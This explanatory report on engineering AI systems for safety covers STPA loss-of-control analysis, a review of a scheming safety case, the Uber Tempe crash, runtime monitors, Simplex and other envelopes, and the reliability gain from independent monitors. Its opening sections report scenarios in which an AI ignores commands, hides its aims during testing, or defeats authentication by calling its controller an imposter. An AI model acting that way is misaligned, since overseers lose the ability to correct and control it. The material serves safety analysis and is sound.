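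STPA covers people and organisations as well as machines, so researchers have also applied it to the possibility that humans will lose control of AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) models a simple case in which human controllers, such as the staff of an AI service provider, oversee a process that contains an AI. For each part of the control loop, it lists ways in which an advanced AI could cause control to fail.

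Barrett and colleagues describe sixteen scenarios in detail, eleven of which are about the human controllers. Five of these involve the controllers' rules and decisions. For example, staff may have no adequate safety limits to enforce, may be unwilling to switch off a system the business depends on, or may react too slowly to an AI that acts much faster. The other six involve mistaken beliefs about the AI, such as overestimating its abilities and giving it work it cannot do. In four of the remaining five scenarios, the AI does not carry out commands, and in the last it defeats an authentication check by claiming that its real controller is an imposter. Barrett and colleagues also list delays and transmission errors as possible causes, since commands to an AI system usually travel over computer networks.

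These numbers reflect how they sorted the scenarios, not how often each would occur. Several of the mistaken beliefs also involve a defective AI, such as one that hides its real aims during testing. Others need no defect. Staff who use a system for the wrong task can lose control of it even if it works exactly as its developers described. In one scenario, the AI understands the system's objectives better than its controllers do and ignores a command because obeying it would create a hazard. Whether that is good behaviour depends on who is right, and the controllers may not be able to tell.

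The study gives analysts a set of prompts, but there is little evidence so far about how well they work. Barrett and colleagues tried them on one hypothetical system, an intelligence agency's AI agent that searches chat messages for bomb threats, and found them straightforward to apply. They did not compare STPA with other methods or consider groups of interacting agents, AI systems that improve themselves, or malicious people.

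An analyst cannot draw a control structure without knowing what an AI is connected to and who oversees it. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, lacked this information. The published paper had no explicit model of the system or its environment. It covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what work, or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal" included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

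The omission matters because even a model that cannot scheme can make an ordinary coding mistake, which would have much worse consequences in a change to Android than in a research notebook. The reviewers say ordinary unreliability could lead to severe harm, but they could not establish whether the case was meant to cover mistakes. They also point out that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. They therefore want such a case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

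The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and they say it may have a system model it did not publish. They praise the case for setting out its argument more openly than most. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. The review therefore reveals a gap in a published argument but does not establish that DeepMind's safeguards were inadequate.

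### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB found from the car's records that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres an hour. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

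| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
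| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Pause ends; system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software's design made the changing labels much more dangerous. Whenever a label changed, the system did not use the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object. It predicted that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were, and that vehicles and bicycles would usually move along their lanes. The designers had made no provision for jaywalkers. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that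 person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement.

Uber had reason to expect such a crossing. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators were used to people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to deal with this. Part of the organisation therefore knew about the hazard, but the software's design did not account for it.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour, but it did not brake hard. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second pause whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. During the pause, the system was to check the hazard and the operator was to take over, but nothing alerted her. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not just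 to reduce the force of the impact. The design also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, so removing the pause alone would not have been enough.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was travelling slightly above the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was meant to work. However,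 Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. The NTSB also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash and rarely looked at video from the camera facing the operator. The company had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in it.

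### What a better component would have changed

If object recognition is the AI component and the rules for prediction and braking are the software around it, a better component might well have prevented the crash. If it had recognised the woman as a pedestrian from the beginning, even the old rules might have predicted her path. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that a better driving system would have prevented the crash, but it does not isolate the effect of better recognition, because Uber had also changed the prediction rules and its engineers knew which crash they were simulating.

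Better recognition would have made some of the design errors less important without removing them. If labels had never changed, the system would never have discarded an object's history. The one-second pause would have remained, although fewer false alarms would have given Uber less reason to keep it. When Uber later removed the pause, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour.

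No improvement in recognition would have switched on the Volvo's emergency braking, put a second operator in the car or created a safety department. Better recognition could even have made the operator less attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when automation rarely fails.

The car's factory braking system is the best evidence from the Tempe crash for a mechanism outside the component. It had its own sensors and would probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe. But an external mechanism adds another interaction that engineers must analyse. Uber could not simply leave the factory system on, because two systems that each brake correctly can interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system has priority.

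### Could an ideal component close every gap?

A supporter of built-in safety could reply that Uber specified its component too narrowly. An ideal specification would cover the whole system, including the doors, the tram line and the condition of the brakes. The component would slow the vehicle when its estimates were uncertain and allow for delays in its own commands. This is a reasonable reply to many of the gaps, particularly omitted hazards and unsafe interactions, because engineers who know that the doors open at zero speed can write this into the specification. Two limits would remain even for a perfect component.

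A component cannot act on information it never receives. Suppose it has received exactly the same information in two different situations. It must then choose its action in the same way in both, so if no action is safe in both, any fixed choice is unsafe in at least one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the choice will then be unsafe at least half the time in one of them. The spacecraft's computer was in this position if the touchdown signal was all it had, because the thruster had to stay on in the air and go off on the ground.

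This limit applies only when no single action is safe in both situations. A shuttle that cannot see behind a parked van can slow down, which is safe whether or not a child is there. Where the limit does apply, the system needs another source of information, such as a radar on the spacecraft that measures height. A separate monitor that receives only the same signal could not tell the situations apart either. Engineers could connect the radar to the AI component or to something else, so the limit alone is not an argument for external mechanisms.

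A component also cannot correct a fault that lies downstream of its output. If the shuttle's only brake line has burst, no braking command has any effect. A good network would detect that the shuttle was not slowing and command a second brake, but only if one had been fitted. The network could attach a cryptographic signature to each command to protect against tampering, but a device at the brakes would have to check the signature and respond if it was wrong. A network whose computer has lost power can do nothing. For faults like these, something outside the component has to act, though it can be as simple as a spring that applies the brakes when the power fails.

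Other limits are practical and may change. One is the opacity of neural networks, on which Bloomfield and Rushby base their argument. They also regard proposals for guaranteed-safe AI as speculative. Both are judgements about present methods, so better interpretability or verification could overturn them. A specification for the whole system would also make verification harder, because engineers would have to show that one network handles traffic, doors, trams and worn brakes correctly, and current proofs cover much narrower properties.

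Some gaps call for organisational rules and oversight rather than a better component or a runtime mechanism. Proof about one version of a network does not carry over to its replacement, so the shuttle's operator needs a rule about who may install an update and what they must test again. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal change procedures, because organisations tend to relax their controls when nothing has gone wrong for a while. At Uber, someone responsible for safety might have questioned the decision to use a single operator. The remedy on the tram line is to write the missing rule, because without it a separate emergency brake that worked perfectly would also stop the shuttle on the rails.

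## How do runtime monitors and safety envelopes work?

A runtime monitor checks an AI component while the system operates and can trigger a response. It compares the system's state, or the action the component proposes, with a safety envelope. The envelope is the set of states from which the system can still stay safe, or the set of actions that keep this possible in a given state. Most of these designs for AI adapt ones that aircraft engineers already use for complicated software.

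### The basic patterns

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how well standard aircraft designs work when one part is an AI component. The simplest design is a single channel, in which the component performs the function alone. On the shuttle, the network would send its commands straight to the brakes and steering, and it would have to meet every safety requirement by itself. Civil aviation expresses some of these requirements as development assurance levels, which set how rigorous the development must be, from A for the most critical functions to E for the least. Engineers have no broadly accepted way to establish how often a learned component will fail, so Fenn and colleagues doubt that a single channel is acceptable for anything beyond minor safety functions.

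Engineers can add a monitor that disconnects the component's output or marks it as invalid. This suits functions the system can safely do without for a while, such as an advisory display. On the shuttle, disconnecting the network would remove a wrong steering command but leave the moving vehicle with nothing steering it.

A backup has the opposite weakness. It can drive the shuttle, but in the basic version of this pattern the main component has to detect its own failure and hand over. It is fairly easy to detect that a computer has stopped producing output, but a network that mistakes the space under a trailer for free road still produces output that looks normal. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that AI components can diagnose such errors in themselves.

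Combining the two patterns addresses both problems, because the monitor detects the trouble and the backup takes over. Engineers can build the monitor and backup from simple, verifiable technology and develop them to level A, while the complicated function only has to reach level C. They must also decide what the monitor observes. Checking the network's inputs requires knowing which ones it handles badly, while checking its outputs requires a definition of a safe output. The monitor can also have its own sensor for conditions known to cause trouble, such as darkness for a network trained on daylight images.

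Fenn and colleagues also discuss designs that correct the AI component's output instead of rejecting it. One substitutes a worst-case value when the component reports high uncertainty, for example by assuming a slippery road when the network's estimate of tyre grip is uncertain. This requires the reported uncertainty to be reliable, but neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Another design enlarges the boxes that a vision network draws around objects, by a factor based on its accuracy in training, so that each box contains the whole object. This doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

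Another design divides the inputs between an AI component and conventional software. One version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system uses neural networks where they perform well and a lookup table elsewhere. Only one of them handles each input, so neither protects against errors in the other. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the design as a single channel in which every part needs full assurance. The design's main benefit is that the networks need less memory and power than a complete table.

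### The Simplex architecture

The best-known combination of a monitor and a backup is the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted high-performance controller, which here is the AI component, a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor with a switch that selects between them. The system repeats this cycle many times a second:

1. The AI component proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts every state that the system could reach before the next check if it took that action, including the worst.
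3. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from all those states, the switch passes on the AI component's action.
4. Otherwise, the switch passes on the fallback controller's action.
5. When a release condition holds, the switch may return control to the AI component.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching condition as a single formula. With a small change to allow for uncertainty, it is:

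u = u_AI if R(x, u_AI) ⊆ S, and u = u_F otherwise

Here x is the current state, u_AI is the proposed action, u_F is the fallback controller's action, and u is the action the system takes. R(x, u_AI) is the set of all states the system could pass through up to the next check. S is the safety envelope, and ⊆ means that every state in R is in S. The original formula uses a single predicted next state instead of a set, which is enough when the designers know exactly how the system will respond.

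The safety envelope S has to meet two conditions. Every state in it must be acceptable, and the fallback controller, starting from any state in S, must keep the system in S for all later time. Mathematicians call a set with the second property forward invariant. The second condition is needed because a system can be heading for unavoidable harm before anything bad has happened. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent the collision.

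Under these conditions, a shuttle that is inside S at one check stays inside S from then on. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the shuttle stays in S until the next check, because the monitor accepts only actions with that result. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback keeps the shuttle in S. Either way, the shuttle is in S at the next check, where the same reasoning applies.

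The argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions, so it holds even for a network that always commands full speed. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major practical advantage, because verifying the monitor and fallback doesn't get harder as the AI component gets more complicated, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when developers retrain the component. They still want some confidence in the AI component itself, and don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for that confidence.

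### The shuttle's envelope

The shuttle's fallback controller can be an emergency brake that stops it in a straight line. If the shuttle moves at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow it by a metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a)

The shuttle's top speed on its loop is 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and on a dry road the emergency brake slows it by 4 metres per second squared, twice the gentle braking in the earlier example. The shuttle travels 3 metres before the brakes respond and another 12.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must intervene before the free distance ahead falls below 15.5 metres. The full envelope is every combination of speed and free distance where the free distance is at least the stopping distance. Once the brakes start slowing the shuttle, each metre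 it travels reduces both the free distance and the remaining stopping distance by a metre, so if it had enough room to stop when braking began, it still does.

Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it has to intervene slightly earlier. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the network proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. By the next check, the shuttle will have travelled about 1 metre and will need 15.8 metres to stop, so the monitor must reject the action if the free distance is below about 16.8 metres. If the network instead proposes slowing at 2 metres per second squared, the monitor needs only about 15.9 metres of free distance to accept the action.

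These figures assume a stationary obstacle. The shuttle takes 2.8 seconds to stop, and in that time a cyclist riding towards it at 5 metres per second covers 14 metres. The monitor would have to react when the cyclist is 29.5 metres away for the shuttle to stop before they meet. On a wet road, the shuttle would need more room.

The fallback also has to end in a state that is safe to remain in. On most of the loop, the shuttle can stop, but if it stops on the tram rails it is outside the envelope even though nothing has hit it. Some systems cannot stop at all. A fixed-wing aircraft can instead circle over a clear area, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from other objects.

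For simple systems, engineers can calculate the whole envelope in advance, as with the stopping formula. When the state has many variables, this is often impossible or produces a much smaller envelope than necessary. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre at each check and accept the AI component's action only if the simulated path avoids danger and ends in a known safe state. This requires more computing during operation, and the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches.

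The component that searches for an escape path does not need to be trustworthy if the monitor verifies each path in simulation before the system relies on it. If the search fails at one check, the system can still follow the last path that passed. The search component could be a neural network, as long as conventional software checks and stores the paths.

### Returning control

The simplest rule after an intervention is to return control to the AI component as soon as its action becomes acceptable again. If a shuttle is close to the edge of its envelope, this rule could make it brake hard and release repeatedly, throwing standing passengers about each time. Engineers call this rapid switching "chatter", and it can also wear out brakes and other moving parts.

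Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which leave the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. The shuttle might wait until it has 5 metres more than it needs, or until it has stopped and the attendant has checked the road. A latch makes the ride smoother but leaves the vehicle under a less capable controller for longer. Using a latch doesn't affect the basic safety argument, because the fallback keeps the system inside the envelope while it has control.

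Researchers still propose this architecture for AI systems. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, such as large language models and models that combine text with images. In their design, testing supplies the known failure modes and the monitor's thresholds, and formal verification supplies the safety constraints.

### Control barrier functions

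Simplex replaces the whole action, but a filter can instead make the smallest change that keeps the action safe. One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the shuttle, h can be the spare room, meaning the free distance minus the stopping distance. The filter requires every action to satisfy

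ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ·h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the designers choose. (The general form allows other increasing functions of h in place of γ·h.) With plenty of spare room, the inequality lets the room shrink quickly. At the edge, h is zero, so the room may not shrink at all. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the one closest to the AI component's proposal:

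minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ·h(x)

If u is the shuttle's acceleration and the obstacle is stationary, ḣ = −v − u·(t + v/a). The first term is the free distance the shuttle uses up as it moves, and the second reflects how slowing down shortens the stopping distance. Suppose γ is 1 per second and the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second. With 25.5 metres of free road, the filter blocks further acceleration. At 19.9 metres, it requires the shuttle to slow by at least 2 metres per second squared, and at 15.5 metres by about 3.6. If the network already brakes harder than this, the filter changes nothing. Simplex would leave the network in control until roughly 16 metres remained, then brake at the full 4 metres per second squared.

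An external filter does a calculation similar to that of the projection layers described earlier, but it runs separately from the network and uses its own measurements. Engineers also have to show that every state in the envelope has at least one permitted action. For example, a shuttle that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared could not meet a requirement to brake at 6.

Hobbs and colleagues say these filters make smooth corrections that avoid chatter, but require harder mathematics and more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering as one of their problems, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A correction that is smooth in the equations may still be jerky when a computer updates it at intervals, so engineers have to test this on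 the hardware itself.

The same 2026 work considers two other alternatives to Simplex. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands in gradually changing proportions, which makes the combined behaviour hard to verify. Reachability methods calculate all the states the system could enter, but they usually enclose those states in a simple shape at each step. The extra space in these shapes accumulates, which is called the wrapping effect, and the monitor may eventually reject safe actions. The work favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and little time to respond.

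### Shields

Some safety rules concern the order of events rather than a distance or speed. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". The missing rule about the tram line could be

G ¬(on the rails ∧ stationary)

which means that the shuttle is never stationary on the rails. A shield is a monitor that engineers generate from a rule like this and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, and either substitutes another action or lets the AI component choose again. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use shields during training, so that a program can try out actions without taking dangerous ones.

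To build a shield, software first lists the situations in the model and removes those that violate the rule. It then removes any situation from which other road users could force a violation whatever the shuttle did, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. The remaining situations form the envelope. For example, if vehicles are queuing beyond the tram line, entering the crossing could leave the shuttle stuck on the rails, so the shield keeps the shuttle back until there is room on the far side.

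The result depends heavily on the model. If pedestrians in the model may step out at any moment, entering the crossing is never safe, so the shuttle will wait forever. The designers might instead assume that a clear space beyond the rails stays clear for the few seconds the crossing takes. The shield is then correct whenever this assumption holds, but a person who runs into the space can still make the shuttle stop on the rails.

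### Responsibility-sensitive distance rules

Traffic always requires assumptions of this kind, because no car could move if it had to allow for everything that other people might do. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules based on what a driver may reasonably expect of others. For a vehicle following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

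d = v·t + ½·p·t² + (v + p·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. The following vehicle has speed v, takes t seconds to respond, and may accelerate by up to p during that time before braking by at least b. The vehicle ahead has speed w and brakes by at most c. The first three terms give the follower's worst stopping distance, and the last subtracts the distance the leader covers while it stops.

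Suppose the shuttle and a car ahead of it both travel at 10 metres per second. With t = 0.3, p = 1, b = 4 and c = 8, the rule requires about 10 metres between them. This is less than the shuttle's stopping distance because the car ahead also moves forward while it brakes. If the distance falls below the minimum, the shuttle has to begin braking within its response time.

The guarantee depends on the limit for the car ahead. If that car hits a lorry and stops dead, the shuttle needs more than 16 metres and will crash into it despite having obeyed the rule. Engineers could choose a more cautious limit, but other drivers would then move into the larger gap, and the shuttle would have to drop back each time. These rules therefore support only the claim that the vehicle will not cause this type of collision while others stay within the stated limits.

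### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle may not cross. It is one of the easiest envelopes to monitor because the monitor needs only the vehicle's position and motion and does not have to recognise anything. But the monitor must act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. A fixed-wing drone flying at 15 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 40 metres. If it flies straight at the fence, it must begin turning at least 40 metres away, and earlier if wind is pushing it towards the boundary.

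A geofence can also conflict with other safety functions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the switch may prioritise avoiding the ground and let the aircraft cross the fence. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify individually, but engineers have to show that the switch handles every combination correctly.

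### The parts in ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard practice called F3269 for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. Hobbs and colleagues describe its first edition as the first ASTM standard on runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. The edition was based on Simplex, and a later one allows other kinds of filter. Fenn and colleagues set out the main parts of the design, using the 2021 edition:

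- **Complex function:** the part that engineers cannot assure to the required level, such as an AI component.
- **Input assurance:** a function that checks and conditions incoming data so that the monitors can rely on it.
- **Safety monitors:** functions that look for invalid inputs, unsafe outputs or other signs that the system may leave its envelope.
- **Switch:** the logic that selects which function controls the aircraft.
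- **Alternative functions:** one or more assured fallbacks, for example one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft.

Everything except the complex function forms a wrapper, which must have a higher level of assurance than the function. Small design choices can break this separation. For example, a vision network usually comes with software that resizes and normalises its images. If the monitor reuses those processed images for efficiency, the software needs the monitor's level of assurance, because a fault in it could corrupt the input to both the network and the monitor.

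Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for a wrapper at level A under present aviation practice. The AI component must reach at least level C, the monitor must detect all its failures under all operating conditions, and none of those failures may cause the monitor to fail. They think partitioning could meet the last condition, but find it unclear whether an AI component can meet the other two. The mathematics of Simplex does not rely on the AI component's behaviour, but developers must still build the component with some care under current certification practice.

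### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is the best evidence that this approach works in service. The untrusted controller is a human pilot, who sometimes flies a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that six manual warning systems preceded the automatic one, but a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot.

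AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, developed Auto GCAS with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The system is a Simplex design with a simulated envelope and a temporary latch. It uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on a stored terrain map, and repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. When this path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

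In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor called on him to recover. The system took over at about the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with normal flying, and to prevent collisions. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when it detects a failure in equipment it depends on, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who predicted that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

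The designers defined a nuisance activation by how much time was left before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation is not a nuisance. The limit is a design criterion, not a measured rate of unnecessary activations in service.

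Flight tests ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, this result implies with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries would fail. The tests only partly resembled real emergencies, because the pilots were alert and the dives were planned. By 2016, the system was on more than 600 F-16s.

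Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave that figure in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* has the same numbers. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. The saves are strong evidence that it can prevent such accidents, but to confirm the percentage, analysts would also need the number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground.

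Avoiding the ground is also a task unusually well suited to a monitor. Terrain does not move, engineers can map it before the flight, and a single manoeuvre that pilots already know works in most emergencies. The shuttle's monitor has to detect pedestrians who appear on no map and may change direction, and hard braking can injure the passengers. The F-16 example therefore supports external mechanisms where the envelope is clear and the recovery is known, but it supports them much less in city traffic. An AI controller may also operate close to its limits much more often than a human pilot does, which would give a monitor many more chances to fail.

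### The AI-flown X-62A

AI agents have flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article on a commercial aviation site, describes mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could take over. According to the article, they never had to disengage the AI agents, and the agents never violated the test boundaries.

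If this account is right, the agents' behavior in those flights is encouraging. But the flights provide little evidence about runtime monitors, because the safety pilots served as both monitor and fallback. Flights in which nobody had to take over also cannot show whether a takeover would have come in time.

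## How much confidence does an independent monitor add?

A separate monitor costs money and introduces interactions that engineers must analyse, so they need to know how much confidence it adds. Testing the AI component alone may be enough to support modest safety claims, but no feasible amount of testing can support the most demanding ones.

### The limits of testing

Suppose the shuttle has run for n hours without a failure, and nobody has any other information about its reliability. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that it will run for another m hours without a failure is

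n/(n + m)

If engineers know nothing else about a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has about a 91 per cent chance of running another 100 hours without failure, but only a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby base their argument about testing on the second figure. Engineers have to test such a system for as long as they want it to last just to have an even chance that it will.

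Aviation sets the hardest target. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole service life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby explain how to turn this requirement into a maximum failure rate in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If ten systems on board each have ten ways to cause a catastrophe, each way may occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Testing one copy of a system for that long would take about 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century.

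Road vehicles have an easier target, but it is still hard to reach. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A driverless car ten times safer, averaging 30 miles an hour, would have one fatal accident in about 33 million hours. A company could drive a fleet of 10,000 cars for that many hours in five months, but it would be testing them on the public. The hours would count only if the software and the streets stayed much the same throughout.

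### Prior confidence in the design

Aircraft engineers avoid the 115,000 years of testing by studying the design until they have good reason to believe it has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this belief with test results. Like all Bayesian inference, it revises an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives, but engineers state only the belief they can defend, such as 95 per cent confidence that the system has no faults, and assume the worst about everything else.

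With that initial belief, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. Suppose that 95 of 100 designs have no faults and the other five have one each. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably show up in the test, and one that causes very rare failures would probably stay hidden for the next 10n hours too. The worst case is a fault in between, which causes about one failure every 4n hours. About four of the five faulty designs would then pass the test, and nearly all of those four would fail in the next 10n hours. About 95 of the 99 designs that passed, or 96 per cent, would keep running. Without the initial belief, the formula above gives only a 1 in 11 chance of another 10n failure-free hours.

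Engineers can also keep gathering evidence while the system is in service. On these figures, 10,000 hours of tests support confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, and the record from that service supports confidence in a longer period after it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The first passengers bear more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

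Most of the 96 per cent comes from the initial 95 per cent, so the method depends on having good reasons for that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody has such reasons for an opaque neural network. For many networks the belief would be false, since an image classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of its test images has faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think language models have huge numbers of individually rare defects, which further training cannot fully remove. Tests can still measure how often such a component fails, but the estimate has to come from the tests alone.

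### Uses that need weaker bounds

Many uses of AI need far less reliability than an airliner. If a component passes all of N randomly chosen tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in N occasions. For an assistant that drafts meeting notes, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may be good enough, and passing 3,000 tests would support that claim without any theory of how the model works. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly provide strong evidence for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000.

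Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They think test results and operating experience can support a plausible assurance case for less critical systems with only modest analysis. But they warn that even 1 in 1,000 is demanding, because the tests must be a random sample of real use and someone must judge correctly whether each one succeeded. For the shuttle, a random sample means testing on wet evenings as well as sunny mornings.

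Testing alone is therefore reasonable for many office tools but not enough for the shuttle. Its operator might show by testing that the network fails to stop for a pedestrian less than once in 1,000 occasions, while the city wants less than once in 100,000. Under certain conditions, a monitor can provide the remaining hundredfold reduction.

### A monitor that may be flawless

Littlewood and Rushby's argument grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it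 is possible to claim it may have no design faults at all.

For the shuttle, a demand is an occasion when it must stop for someone in its path. Let p be the network's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. A flawless monitor would never fail on any demand, however long it ran. Let q be the probability that the shuttle's monitor is not flawless. The argument has four steps:

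1. The shuttle fails on a demand only if the network and the monitor both fail. Since a flawless monitor never fails, this requires a network failure and a flawed monitor.
2. A flawed monitor might still catch many of the network's failures, but the argument cautiously assumes that it catches none.
3. A flaw is a fixed property of the monitor's design, present whichever demand comes next. Knowing that the monitor has a flaw therefore doesn't change the chance that the network fails on this demand, which is still p.
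4. The chance that the network fails and the monitor is flawed is therefore p multiplied by q, and the chance that the shuttle fails is at most p·q.

With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Engineers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure to support that figure by testing the whole shuttle. With the monitor, they need about 3,000 tests of the network and good reasons to be 99 per cent confident in the monitor, which is a simple piece of equipment.

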